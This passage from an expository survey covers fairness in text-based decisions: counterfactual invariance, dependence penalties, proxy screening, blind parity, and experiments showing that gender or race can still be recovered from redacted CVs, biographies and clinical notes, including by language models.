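f(X(a)) = f(X(a′)) for all values a and a′,

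except perhaps in cases that have probability zero.

A woman whose CV lists a netball club might have listed rugby if she had been a man. Counterfactual invariance requires the same decision on both versions of the CV. This is far more demanding than the common test of swapping "she" for "he", which every reader passes on a redacted CV because it has no pronouns to swap.

Nobody can check the definition directly, because each applicant writes only one of the two CVs. Veitch and colleagues therefore look for conditions on observed data that every invariant predictor must meet. They divide the text into three parts by causal role: a part that A does not influence, a part that has no causal link to Y, and a part with causal links to both A and Y. An invariant predictor uses only the part that A does not influence, which I will call the unaffected text.

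The direction of causation between text and label also matters. Shoppers read a product review and then vote on whether it was helpful, so the text causes the label. If the label is a film critic's opinion, it causes the text, because the critic forms the opinion first and then writes the review to express it. In hiring, the direction depends on the label. A recruiter's rating is caused by the CV, while a skill the applicant already has causes what the CV says.

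Finally, A and Y can be associated without either causing the other. They may have a common cause, or the dataset may select cases by both, as when it includes only films with at least 100 reviews and only excellent horror films attract that many. Theorem 3.2 gives the condition that every invariant predictor meets in each situation:

| Causal direction | Non-causal link between A and Y | Condition |
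|---|---|---|
| Label causes text | Common cause, selection or both | f(X) ⊥ A \| Y (equalized odds) |
| Text causes label | Common cause, no selection | f(X) ⊥ A (demographic parity) |
| Text causes label | Selection, no common cause, and a purely spurious association | f(X) ⊥ A \| Y (equalized odds) |

"Purely spurious" means that once one knows A and the unaffected text, the rest of the text does not help to predict Y.

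The proof reads these conditions off the causal graphs. When the label causes the text, any path from A to the unaffected text runs through Y, and holding Y fixed blocks it. When the text causes the label, Y is a collider. The unaffected text is then independent of A to begin with, and holding Y fixed can create an association between them. Selection by A and Y creates one too, along the path

unaffected text → Y → selection ← A,

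and here holding Y fixed blocks the path again.

The causal direction between label and text matters. In the earlier groups with 60 and 40 qualified applicants, suppose the label causes the text, so that 90% of qualified and 20% of unqualified people list a certificate, regardless of group. An employer who selects everyone with the certificate ignores everything that A influences and meets equalized odds, but selects 62% of group 1 and 48% of group 2.

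Now suppose the label is a recruiter's approval. Half of each group list the certificate. Ancestry affects both which group people belong to and where they live, so group 1 applies to a lenient office and group 2 to a strict one. The lenient office approves 90% of CVs with the certificate and 50% of those without. The strict office approves 70% and 10%. Selecting everyone with the certificate now gives demographic parity, since it selects 50% of each group. But it selects 64% of approved applicants in group 1 and 88% in group 2, so it fails equalized odds.

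For a demographic attribute, counterfactual invariance is equivalent to counterfactual fairness. Veitch and colleagues suggest that one could treat it as the fundamental requirement and choose between parity and equalized odds based on the causal structure, but they leave open whether that is ethically sound.

This resolves the conflict only if the causal structure is known. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, points out that the causal direction between label and text is often debatable, because a writer may have the label in mind but an annotator has to read the text to arrive at it. The graph in which the label causes the text also has no arrow from A to Y, so it is wrong if gender affects schooling and schooling affects who is qualified.

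### Training with a penalty for dependence

To push a model towards the right condition, Veitch and colleagues add a penalty to its training loss. The penalty uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two distributions that one can estimate from samples. It needs a similarity function, or kernel, which is close to 1 for outputs that are near each other and close to 0 for outputs that are far apart. Then

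MMD² = average similarity within group 1 + average similarity within group 2 − 2 × average similarity between the groups.

If both groups receive the same distribution of outputs, pairs from different groups are on average as similar as pairs from the same group, and the result is zero. With the Gaussian kernel that Veitch and colleagues use, the result is zero only if the distributions are the same. Comparing only the averages would miss some differences. For example, if everyone in one group scores 0.5, while half of the other group scores 0.1 and half scores 0.9, both averages are 0.5, but a cut-off of 0.6 accepts nobody from the first group and half of the second.

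The marginal penalty is the MMD between the model's outputs for the two values of A, and it enforces demographic parity. The conditional penalty is the sum of two such MMDs, one among cases with Y = 0 and one among cases with Y = 1, and it enforces equalized odds. A multiplier, λ, sets the penalty's weight relative to ordinary prediction error.

The experiments used BERT, an early language model, and mostly Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery. In one experiment, the label Y was whether a review gave four or five stars, and A was the result of a coin toss. The researchers wrote A into the text by adding one of two meaningless suffixes to common words such as "the". They then selected reviews so that A and Y agreed only 30% of the time, which left 13,315 for training. Because the rating causes the text, the conditional penalty is the one that matches this causal direction. When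 the researchers swapped the suffixes in test reviews, the model trained with the conditional penalty changed its predicted label in 1.4% of cases. The lowest rate with the marginal penalty was 2.8%, and a marginal penalty strong enough to improve invariance also reduced accuracy.

Two further experiments used real associations, with positive or negative sentiment as A. One predicted helpfulness votes from 58,393 training reviews, where the text causes the label. The other predicted whether a product had the category tag "Clothing" from 157,616 reviews, where the label causes the text. The test swapped positive adjectives for negative ones and vice versa. In both experiments, the matching penalty made predictions less sensitive to the swap. In the clothing task, the marginal penalty made them more sensitive.

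The certificate example suggests how that can happen. A model that relies only on the certificate selects 62% of group 1 and 48% of group 2, and the marginal penalty applies to this gap. The model can close the gap by giving the certificate less weight, which lowers accuracy, or by giving extra credit for phrases typical of group 2. The extra credit makes the decision depend on text that A influences, and so moves the model away from invariance.

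Veitch and colleagues also varied how often sentiment and label agreed in the test data, from 30%, as in training, to 80% and beyond. At 80% on the helpfulness task, the model without a penalty did worse than chance. Models with the matching penalty did much better, but were somewhat less accurate on data like the training data. The theory predicts this under some further assumptions, because if only the non-causal link between A and Y changes, the best invariant predictor in the old data is still the best invariant predictor in the new.

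The last experiment used pairs of sentences that annotators had written to contradict each other, agree or be neutral. Negation words such as "not" were much more common in the contradictions. The conditional penalty greatly improved accuracy on the combination of label and negation where accuracy was lowest, but the marginal penalty did not help.

None of these attributes is demographic. Adding a suffix to "the" leaves the rest of the review unchanged, so the model has plenty of unaffected text to use. Gender or race, however, may influence a person's choice of school, job, hobby and wording, and a CV may contain very little that is unaffected by either.

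### What an independence test cannot guarantee

By Theorem 3.2, invariance implies independence, but the converse does not hold, as Veitch and colleagues acknowledge. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) shows how far independence can fall short of invariance, using an example with only two variables, a binary attribute and a binary outcome that the attribute may influence.

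Suppose the outcome is a hiring decision. Each applicant is one of four types, depending on whether they would be hired if they belonged to one group and whether they would be hired if they belonged to the other. Suppose also that each type makes up the same share of both groups.

| Type of applicant | Employer P | Employer Q |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted in either group | 50% | 0% |
| Rejected in either group | 50% | 0% |
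| Accepted only as a member of group 1 | 0% | 50% |
| Accepted only as a member of group 2 | 0% | 50% |
| **Acceptance rate in each group** | **50%** | **50%** |
| **Decisions that would change with A** | **0%** | **100%** |

Employers P and Q both accept half of each group, so an auditor who sees only groups and decisions cannot tell the two employers apart, even though all of Q's decisions depend on the group and none of P's do.

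More generally, let r be the acceptance rate in both groups and q the share of applicants whom the employer would accept whichever group they were in. The share of decisions that would stay the same if the applicant's group changed is 1 − 2r + 2q, so full invariance requires q = r. The data determine r but not q, which can lie anywhere from the larger of 0 and 2r − 1 up to r.

Fawkes and Evans prove that no set of independence conditions limits how often a prediction would change if A changed. The acceptance rate can limit it, however. If an employer accepts 20% of each group, at most 40% of decisions could change. This limit is weak because it still allows for the possibility that every accepted applicant would have been rejected if they had belonged to the other group.

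Their other main result is that, in almost all causal models with discrete variables, an invariant predictor can use only variables that A does not influence, directly or indirectly. If A influences everything in the text, the only invariant predictors are constant, such as inviting everyone or no one. The exceptions require influences that cancel exactly.

This is a serious problem for exact counterfactual fairness, since many researchers believe that race and gender affect almost everything about a person. It does not rule out predictors whose labels change only rarely, like the one that changed 1.4% of its labels when the suffixes changed. But an organisation would need credible pairs of texts to measure that rate, and there is no obvious way to write the CV an applicant would have had after a lifetime as a member of another group.

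Eisenstein makes a similar point about single words. In restaurant reviews, "pizza" may predict a positive label because reviewers like pizza, even though changing the dish would not change the sentiment. Conversely, if negated and plain sentences are equally common among positive and negative reviews, neither "isn't" nor "delicious" predicts the label alone, even though changing either word reverses the meaning. This is the two-coin pattern for which Theorem 3.1 fails. Eisenstein concludes that deciding which associations are spurious requires knowledge of the subject.

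### Neutral and objectionable dependence

One objection to both demographic parity and counterfactual invariance is that some dependence on a demographic attribute is legitimate. Breast cancer is far more common in women than in men, so a model that flagged equal shares of both would miss cancers in women or raise false alarms in men. Equalized odds works better in this case because it allows prediction rates to differ where disease rates differ. But it doesn't distinguish between good and bad reasons for a difference in the labels.

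*Procedural Fairness Through Decoupling Objectionable Data Generating Components* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proposes classifying each causal link as objectionable if it is a problematic part of how the data came about, and neutral otherwise. Objectionable links could start from an accent or body size, not only from a legally protected attribute.

Tang and colleagues also show that correcting the objectionable links can distort the neutral ones. In a simulated linear model, they applied two published fairness constraints that target the same unfair paths from A to the outcome. Both also changed the weight of a background variable unrelated to A, by different amounts. The equivalent in hiring would be a gender correction that changed how much a year of experience counts for everyone. They see no principled reason to prefer one such distortion to another.

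Their remedy keeps the fitted model and changes its inputs. They first estimate every link without a fairness constraint. To make a prediction, they feed a fixed reference value into each objectionable link and the person's actual values into the neutral ones, then compute the resulting effects through the graph. Following the philosopher John Rawls, they choose the reference values that give the least advantaged group the best average prediction.

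One experiment on American census data treated the links from sex to income and from marital status to income as objectionable. Women fared best when everyone was given the reference value "female" on the link from sex and "married" on the link from marital status. This raised women's approval rates above those of the unconstrained model, whereas an earlier counterfactual method lowered the already very low rate among women with low incomes.

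The approach requires a causal graph and agreement on which links are objectionable. It is also hard to apply to text. In a clinical note, the patient's sex may affect the disease and therefore the symptoms, which is neutral, but it may also affect how seriously the doctor took the patient, which is objectionable. A single sentence, such as one saying that the patient "claims" to be in severe pain, can reflect both influences, so there is no separate input for the objectionable one that could be replaced.

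### Parity when the model cannot see the attribute

Many debiasing methods use A in training to equalise rates between groups but withhold it from the finished model. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, argue that such a model can raise one group's rate only by rewarding features typical of that group, which penalises members of the group who lack them.

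Suppose that in the netball example, women's interview rate is 10 percentage points below men's for reasons unrelated to netball, and the employer wants to close the gap with a bonus for listing the club. Women list it 35 points more often, so the bonus has to raise the chance of an interview by about 29 points. Forty women and five men receive it. The other 60 women gain nothing, and if the number of interviews is fixed, their chances fall.

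Lipton and colleagues simulated 2,000 job applicants and an employer who hired purely on work experience. On average, men had 11 years of experience and women had 5, and women had longer hair. A published method for blind parity brought women's hiring rate to 105% of men's by rewarding long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience and accepted some long-haired men whose experience alone would not have been enough.

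They found the same pattern with about 9,000 real applicants to a master's programme in computer science. Men and women had almost equal admission rates, so the researchers created a bias by changing a quarter of the admitted women's labels to rejections. The other features predicted gender only weakly, with an AUC of 0.59. The blind method turned 43 admissions in the test data into rejections, including those of 5 women whose other features resembled the men's.

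Their alternative is to show the decision-maker the attribute and set a separate threshold for each group. They prove that this gives the highest accuracy for any required degree of parity. It also keeps the ranking within each group, so a better-qualified woman never loses her place to a less qualified one because of her hair. In the admissions data, the blind method could raise women's admission rate to at most 77.6% of men's. Separate thresholds raised it to 78.3% at the same accuracy, and to about 100% with a further loss of less than one percentage point of accuracy.

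One objection to separate thresholds is that they treat people differently by group, which the law may forbid. Lipton and colleagues answer that blindness can be a technicality, because a blind model can reproduce any rule that uses A openly if the other features reveal A completely. Blind methods also give developers an incentive to add features that predict only group membership. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) discusses the hair example and warns that the incentives such a system creates may lead it to amplify the injustice it was meant to reduce.

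### Using a guessed attribute

An organisation with no record of A might guess it and then apply a group-specific correction. As the netball and military-service example showed, decisions can be independent of the guess but still depend on the true attribute. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* proves that the correction can also fail when it uses the guess, even if it would work perfectly with the true attribute.

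In its counterexample, scores in group 1 are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and scores in group 2 between 0.5 and 1. A correction that uses the true groups spreads both evenly between 0.25 and 1, so half of each group end up above 0.625. Without the true groups, the best guess is group 1 for scores below 0.5 and group 2 for scores above. Everyone in group 1 with a score above 0.5 then gets the correction meant for group 2, and only 25% of group 1 end up above 0.625, compared with 50% of group 2.

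A hard guess treats someone who is 51% likely to belong to a group like someone who is 99% likely. The paper's own method, FAUST, keeps the probabilities. For each person with features x, it calculates

P(group 1 | x) / P(group 1) − P(group 2 | x) / P(group 2).

With women as group 1, this is 1.56 for a CV that lists netball and −0.45 for one that does not. FAUST matches people with positive values to people with negative values and moves their predictions closer together. In tests on the grades of 20,649 law students and the crime rates of 1,994 American communities, it generally matched or beat earlier methods. The version with hard guesses did worse.

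FAUST can also stop short of full parity in two ways. It can move everybody's prediction part of the way, or it can give some people exactly equal predictions and leave the rest unchanged. Both require a sample with recorded attributes to estimate the probabilities. Because FAUST infers group membership from the features, Lipton and colleagues' complaint about people who resemble the other group also applies to it.

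### Proxy capacity

Lenders often try to limit dependence at the source by screening each feature before a model uses it. Sharma defines the proxy capacity of a feature by its most revealing value or range of values. For a numerical feature, one can divide the records into tenths, calculate the group's share of each tenth and take the largest share. The feature fails if that share reaches the threshold

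T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ),

where π is the group's share of the whole population and B is the required strength of evidence. With B = 19, the threshold is 95% for a group that makes up half the population, 83% for a fifth and 37% for 3%.

Whether a phrase passes depends heavily on the choice of B. Women list the netball club eight times as often as men, so the phrase fails at B = 3. It passes at B = 19, even though it was enough to produce a gap of 10.5 points in interview rates.

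In simulations with 10,000 records, the test detected features that average measures missed. One feature indicated group membership only within a narrow range of its values. In the tenth of records where the feature was most revealing, 91% belonged to the group, but its AUC across all records was 0.52, barely above chance.

Sharma adjusts a feature that fails the test instead of deleting it. A second model uses the other features to calculate a correction for each record, and is trained to minimise the largest group share plus a penalty for large corrections. On simulated data, this cut the largest share by 35 to 72%, and strongly predictive features that had failed the test kept 68 to 90% of their value to the final model. In Californian census data, a low level of schooling was associated with people giving their race as "some other race". The adjustment cut the largest share from 29% to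 about 16%, compared with a population share of 12%, and kept about three quarters of what schooling added to the prediction of income.

However, the final model receives the adjusted feature together with the other features, so it could recalculate the correction and subtract it. The inputs together therefore contain exactly as much information about A as before. The adjustment only makes one column look less revealing, which may matter to a regulator who reviews columns one at a time. Sharma does say that the method covers single features and that several features may reveal a group jointly. Sharma's employer, the lending company Upstart, funded the work and has applied for patents on it.

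Sharma also suggests a version for language models. A classifier would estimate group membership from the whole input, and a second step would rewrite any text that reveals too much about membership, for instance into standard dialect. Unlike a numerical correction, a rewrite could permanently remove information. Researchers have not yet tested extensively whether such rewrites preserve the meaning.

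## Experiments that remove demographic terms and try to recover the attribute from the text

To measure how much a text still reveals about a demographic attribute A after redaction, researchers usually collect texts by or about people whose A is on record, delete the explicit mentions in one or more steps, and after each step train a classifier to guess A from what remains. Some also ask people to guess. The more careful experiments check whether the redacted text still serves its purpose, because deleting all the text in a job application would hide A but leave the recruiter nothing to assess.

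### Accuracy and AUROC

The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of guesses that are right. It is misleading when one group is much larger than the other. If 83% of a collection of biographies are about men, guessing "man" every time is 83% accurate. If 40% of the women's biographies and 5% of the men's mention a netball club, as in the CV example, guessing "woman" for those biographies and "man" otherwise raises accuracy only to 85.7%, even though the mention is eight times as common in the women's biographies.

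AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the same measure as the AUC in the discussion of proxies. A classifier gives each text a score, and a cut-off turns the scores into guesses. For every possible cut-off, the curve plots the share of women the classifier correctly labels as women against the share of men it wrongly labels as women. The area under the curve reflects comparisons of one woman with one man, so it doesn't depend on the sizes of the groups. The netball phrase therefore has the same AUROC here, 0.675, as it did among the 200 applicants.

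A high score shows that the text contains information about A, but a weak classifier can score poorly even when that information is there. In *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, Parasurama and Sedoc (2021) tried three classifiers on the same kind of résumés, from which they had removed names, gendered words and hobbies. A classifier that averaged numerical representations of the words reached an AUROC of 0.68, and one that used weighted word counts reached 0.75. BigBird, a neural network that processes words in context, reached 0.82. An auditor who used only the first classifier would have underestimated how well gender can be predicted from the résumés.

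### Early tests on biographies, résumés and nursing notes

In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 online biographies of people in 28 occupations and deleted first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mr". Occupation can itself reveal gender, since nurses are mostly women and surgeons mostly men, so the researchers trained their gender classifiers on 42,000 biographies with equal numbers of women and men in each of 21 occupations. With occupation as the label Y, this tests whether the text is independent of gender given occupation (X ⊥ A | Y). It is not, because a classifier using word counts identified gender with 65.5% accuracy and a neural network with 68.2%, while chance would give 50%.

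The network relied most on "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female", which remained in the text because they were not on the deletion list. A longer list would remove these words, but De-Arteaga and colleagues also plotted how strongly every word in the vocabulary correlates with gender, and concluded that deleting all the correlated words would not be feasible.

Parasurama and Sedoc tested how much gender information can be deleted from résumés. They had 709,000 résumés from applicants to eight American IT firms, and matched 174,000 men with women who had the same degree and field of study and similar experience and skills.

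| Removed from the matched résumés | Classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Word counts | 0.85 |
| Names, email addresses and links | Word counts | 0.78 |
| Also gendered words such as "waitress" | Word counts | 0.75 |
| Also hobbies | Word counts | 0.75 |
| The same | BigBird | 0.82 |
| Also the 1,000 features that best predict gender | BigBird, not retrained | 0.78 |
| Also the top 10,000 | BigBird, not retrained | 0.72 |
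| Also the top 40,000 | BigBird, not retrained | 0.54 |

Deleting hobbies made almost no difference, presumably because the classifier still had thousands of other words to use. Parasurama and Sedoc trained BigBird before they removed the features, so the last three rows don't necessarily show steady progress towards independence. An AUROC of 0.54 shows only that this model had lost the clues it had learnt to use. A model trained on the stripped résumés might have found others.

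The deletions also weakened a second model, which predicted which applicants the firms had called back. Its performance did not drop until the AUROC for gender had fallen to about 0.7, but it was useless once 40,000 features had been deleted.

Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Write It Like You See It*, tested whether race could be recovered from text that people write about others. They deleted words such as "Black", "African-American" and "Caucasian" from nursing notes for about 58,000 Black and white patients at two American hospitals. Their best classifiers still predicted the patients' race with an AUC of 0.83 at one hospital and 0.78 at the other. Removing the 25 most predictive words for each race lowered the higher AUC only to 0.73.

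Adam and colleagues also showed redacted notes to 42 physicians, who identified the patient's race correctly 54% of the time. Each physician saw ten notes, chosen so that a model had been right about four, wrong about four and unsure about two. The model therefore also did about as well as chance on these notes, and its AUC of 0.83 came from reading all of a patient's notes together. This makes the comparison unfair to the physicians, though Adam and colleagues conclude from it that human experts cannot do what the models can. The physicians called about three quarters of their answers complete guesses, which suggests that a doctor who reviews a model's recommendations would probably not notice that the model had inferred race.

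Notes written by language models have the same problem. In *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026), a simple word-based classifier predicted patients' demographics better than chance from machine-written clinical summaries, even though most of the summarisation methods rarely produced explicit racial terms.

### Three steps of redaction in biographies and obituaries

In *Bias Aware AI*, a report from the University at Buffalo, Saran and George applied a more thorough redaction to two sets of Wikipedia biographies and to obituaries from the *New York Times*. In step 1, they replaced titles such as "Mr." and "Mrs." with "Mx.". In step 2, they changed "he" and "she" to "they", and the other pronouns to match. In step 3, they replaced the subject's name with "This person" and gendered nouns with neutral ones, so that "actor" and "actress" both became "performer".

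Three models predicted gender: a classifier using word counts, the language model BERT after training on the task, and LLaMA-2, a larger language model that received only instructions. The table gives their accuracy after step 1 and after step 3.

| Texts | Always guessing "man" | Word counts | BERT | LLaMA-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 728,321 short Wikipedia biographies | 83% | 91.1% → 86.5% | 92.3% → 88.2% | 95.2% → 82.8% |
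| 99,994 longer Wikipedia biographies | 70% | 94.7% → 92.7% | 93.2% → 87.7% | not tested |
| 26,661 obituaries | 82% | 93.5% → 89.2% | 96.5% → 96.4% | 97.9% → 86.5% |

The final figures for the short biographies are not well above chance, although Saran and George describe all the final figures that way. LLaMA-2's 82.8% is no better than always guessing "man", and the 86.5% from word counts is close to what the netball phrase alone would achieve in such a population. An AUROC would have shown how much information was left. The longer biographies are much better evidence, because 92.7% is far above 70%. They average 458 words, compared with 117 for the short ones, so a classifier has more clues to combine.

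Some labels could also be wrong, because Saran and George counted a text as being about a man if it originally had more masculine than feminine pronouns. An obituary for a woman that dwells on her husband could therefore be labeled as being about a man. Saran and George discuss how redaction could make the text less useful for other purposes, but they do not measure this.

On the short biographies after step 3, the word-count classifier scored 86.5% when retrained on text with the same redaction and 84.4% when kept fixed after training on step 1 text. (These figures contradict the report's commentary that the fixed classifier did better.) The difference is small, but it suggests that Parasurama and Sedoc's 0.54 is too optimistic.

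### Why each kind of redaction leaves something behind

A list of gendered words misses words that are merely more common in one group. In the Buffalo data, "Harvard", "army" and "heart attack" pointed to men, and "singer" and "breast cancer" to women. On the résumés, BigBird associated "forklift" with men and "Wellesley", the name of a women's college, with women.

Extending the list of words to delete is difficult because a word's meaning depends on its neighbours. In the obituaries, "air" was the sixth strongest sign that the subject was a man. Saran and George found that "air force" accounts for much of this, with 782 occurrences in men's obituaries and 11 in women's. Phrases such as "fresh air" and "on the air" occurred 156 times in men's obituaries and 95 times in women's, which they call balanced. But the collection has about 4.6 obituaries of men for every one of a woman, so these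 phrases are nearly three times as common per obituary for women. Deleting "air" therefore removes clues to both genders, along with some of the text's meaning.

Clues can also combine across a whole text. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a post whose writer complains about traffic near the "Industrial Area" roundabout, mentions the time of the Maghrib prayer and the price of karak tea, and recalls watching the 2010 Asian Games after school. No single detail identifies the writer, but together the details suggest someone in Doha aged about 28 to 33.

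The words that reveal an attribute are often part of the text's subject matter. Deleting "world war" from an obituary removes part of the account of the person's life, and leaving sickle cell disease out of a nursing note could be dangerous. Other differences are worth investigating rather than deleting. Adam and colleagues found that "reddened", "pale" and "bruising" strongly predicted that a patient was white, although there is no clinical reason for bruising to be rarer in Black patients. Nurses may be overlooking bruises on darker skin.

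Two people can also describe the same work differently. Among the adverbs that best predicted gender on the IT résumés were "collaboratively" and "diligently" for women, and "personally" and "aggressively" for men. Language models can introduce such differences too. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026), Leininger, Veit and colleagues had several models write German résumés from 30 real job-seekers' profiles. They paired every profile with the same 40 names, so the qualifications were identical for male and female names. They then removed the names and neutralised gendered nouns. A word-based classifier could still tell whether the name had been male or female, with an AUC of 0.90 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.92 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 0.75 for one version of Qwen 3. It could barely tell German names from Turkish ones, with AUCs between 0.50 and 0.54.

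The strongest clue to gender was the gender-neutral word *Fachkraft* (specialist), which the models used more often for women. For men, GPT-4o-mini more often wrote *Fachmann*. Leininger and colleagues replaced both *Fachmann* and the feminine *Fachfrau* with *Fach-mann/-frau* to neutralise the gendered endings. The new expression became a reliable sign of a man because the redaction kept the distinction between *Fachmann* and *Fachkraft*.

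English leaves similar traces. After step 3 in the Buffalo experiment, "performer" suggested a woman, presumably because acting is more common in the women's biographies than in the men's. Replacing "his wife" with "their wife" still leaves a strong hint that the person is a man. Saran and George also sorted 1,200 of LLaMA-2's explanations for its guesses. About 28% cited occupational stereotypes, and 21% cited names that the software had failed to remove, often non-Western ones. Another 12% took the neutral "they" as a sign of a man. A model's stated reason may not be what produced its guess, but the leftover names were in the text.

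### Language models that guess from ordinary text

The classifiers in the early studies had to learn from thousands of texts by people whose attribute was known, but a language model needs only a prompt. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gave nine models the comments from 520 Reddit profiles and asked for eight attributes. GPT-4 answered correctly about 85.5% of the time overall, with accuracies of 97.8% for sex, 86.2% for location, 78.3% for age and 62.5% for income. In one of the paper's examples, a commuter complains of waiting for a "hook turn", a traffic manoeuvre associated with Melbourne.

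They then ran the comments through a commercial anonymiser, which removed details including places, organisations, dates and ages. GPT-4's accuracy at inferring location fell only to about 55%. The tool worked best where people had stated the attribute outright, cutting accuracy from 85.0% to 43.9%. For attributes that took human readers some reasoning to work out, accuracy fell from 77.9% to 64.2%.

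These figures cover only attributes that a person could work out from the text. Staab and colleagues had no independent record of who the users were, so they read the profiles and labelled what they could infer with reasonable certainty, which gave 1,066 labels out of a possible 4,160. GPT-4 therefore matched careful human readers on about a quarter of the attributes, at roughly a hundredth of the cost, and its accuracy on the rest is unknown.

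*SPARC* (Tsaprazlis, Yi and colleagues, 2026) used podcast transcripts to test whether language models could tell if two speakers were of the same sex. It reports the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the cut-off where wrongly accepting a pair is as likely as wrongly rejecting one. Chance is 0.5. When the speakers came from different episodes, GPT-5-mini reached 0.377 and Llama-3.3-70B reached 0.420. Judgements about age were close to chance. The transcripts contain some information about sex, but far less than the Reddit results might suggest.

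Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, chose short answers about happiness that defy expectations. The writers were three students aged 17, 28 and 45, and the youngest wrote the most formal answer. When asked to match the answers to ages and genders, Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time. Grok 4.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V4 were right between 23% and 35% of the time, where guessing gives 33%, but their average stated confidence was 73% to 88%. They usually attributed the teenager's answer to the 28-year-old woman. Without the list of candidates, even Claude Fable 5 put the teenager's age within the accepted range only 26% of the time. Three texts are too few to establish how often models make this mistake, but they show that a model can be confident and wrong because it treats formal writing as a sign that the writer is older.

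A model can also treat people unfairly when it guesses their demographic attributes wrongly. For example, a model that marks older applicants down would be unfair to a younger applicant if it took their formal writing as a sign of age. *DAIQ* (2025) tests for unfounded guesses by asking models who wrote a question that contains no demographic cue, where the right response is to decline.

### Rewriting instead of deleting

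*Can Large Language Models (or Humans) Disentangle Text?* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models can remove subtle clues as well as detect them. The goal was to hide the sentiment of 2,000 Amazon reviews, meaning whether each was positive or negative, while preserving the product category. In the most successful method, the model listed the passages that revealed sentiment and then rewrote the review without them. Three people followed the same procedure on 152 reviews. The researchers then trained new classifiers on the rewritten text.

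| Version of the reviews | Accuracy on sentiment | Accuracy on category |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.885 | 0.946 |
| GPT-4, following examples | 0.824 | 0.955 |
| GPT-4, listing then rewriting | 0.757 | 0.945 |
| Mistral 7B, listing then rewriting | 0.841 | 0.953 |
| People, listing then rewriting | 0.800 | 0.842 |

Removing sentiment completely would have lowered the accuracy of predicting it to about 0.5. GPT-4 achieved about a third of that reduction and preserved the category almost perfectly. The human sample is too small to show whether people did better or worse than GPT-4, since its margin of error is 0.145 either way. Altering the reviews' numerical representations instead of their words lowered accuracy on sentiment to 0.524 without reducing accuracy on the category, but it doesn't produce readable text.

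Gender could be easier or harder to remove from a CV than sentiment is from a review. It could be easier because reviews are written to express sentiment, whereas CVs are rarely about gender. It could be harder because gender is closely tied to the work history that a recruiter needs to see, while sentiment has little to do with whether the product is a camera or a book. GPT-4 is also several generations old, so newer models might perform differently.

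Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues asked for a single rewrite without checking what a reader could still infer. Under similar conditions in *Beyond PII* (2025), ChatGPT blocked the targeted inference in 50% of texts. Rescriber, a privacy tool, blocked it in 24% when it inserted placeholders and 12% when it substituted vaguer wording. A rewrite fails if it leaves in the clue that reveals the attribute. For example, one participant deleted "career-wise" from a remark about the benefits of an MBA but kept the mention of the MBA. Adversarial anonymisation addresses this by alternating between an adversary, which infers whatever attributes it still can, and an anonymiser, which edits the text to prevent those inferences. *GRASP* (2026) trains one model to perform both roles and to judge whether the text has kept its meaning.

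### Recoverable and used

These guessing experiments test whether the demographic attribute can be recovered from the text, not whether a decision depends on it. A model may not use information that is recoverable, so researchers have to examine its decisions to find out whether it does.

In *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, a 2026 workshop paper, Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys tried to predict gender from 24,000 synthetic CVs, half of them women's, before and after removing names, pronouns and titles from the biographies. Each CV has a short biography and structured fields such as education and experience. Nine language models converted the biographies into numerical representations, and a neural network predicted gender from these and the structured fields. Its accuracy was 97 to 99.5% with the original biographies and 75 to 80%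 with the edited ones. At 80% accuracy, an employer who interviewed everyone the network classified as male would interview 83% of the men and 23% of the women.

The researchers trained a second network to score applicants, using past scores that disadvantaged women. The dataset also includes unbiased scores, so they could identify the 100 best applicants and check how many the network ranked in its own top 100. With the original biographies, its top 100 included 90 to 98% of the men among the best applicants but only 35 to 47% of the women. With redacted biographies, it included 78 to 86% of the men and 61 to 71% of the women. Redaction removed most of the disparity, even though gender remained fairly easy to guess.

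Among the nine representations, there is also no sign that those that leaked more information about gender led to more bias. The one that revealed gender most accurately after redaction (80.2%) left a gap of 15 percentage points between women and men. Another was among the least revealing (74.9%) but left the largest gap, 21 points. Each gap is based on only about 50 women and 50 men, so the ranking is uncertain.

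Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys also tried adversarial training, which adjusts the network's internal representation so that a gender classifier attached to it fails. With the original biographies, this narrowed the gap for all nine models, though usually by less than redaction did. Combined with redaction, it helped some models and hurt others.

Adam and colleagues simulated how a model picks up bias from redacted notes. They took real notes from equal numbers of Black and white patients, randomly assigned half the patients a condition that needed treatment, and invented past decisions that treated eligible white patients more often. They then trained a model on these decisions, using the condition and the redacted notes as inputs. When the past gap in treatment was 10 percentage points, the gap in the model's recommendations was 3 points, and when the past gap was 30 points, it was nearly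 10, so about a third of the gap remained in both cases. This is the same weight shift as in the regression example.

*Bias in Bios* gives more direct evidence of the same shift. De-Arteaga and colleagues trained a network to predict occupation from biographies with names and pronouns removed, and it gave more weight to the word "women" than a network trained with them included. It did so even for occupations that it predicted equally well for women and men, so using gender does not always produce a gap. Overall, removing names and pronouns narrowed the gaps and left accuracy about the same, but the network still tended to do worse for women in occupations with few women.

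Models can recover an attribute from text and apparently not use it. For *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) wrote 620 résumés for jobs in Sydney that differed only in a paragraph about community activities and interests. Every résumé listed English as the only language, because Tan and colleagues had traced most of the ethnic information in anonymised résumés to declared languages. Nine models were given five options for each applicant's background and could pick one or decline to guess. They were always right when the cues were explicit, and right 9 to 69% of the time, depending on the model, when the cues were subtlest. Yet when they rated the same résumés for suitability, any common difference between minority and Anglo applicants was below 0.13 points on a 100-point scale.

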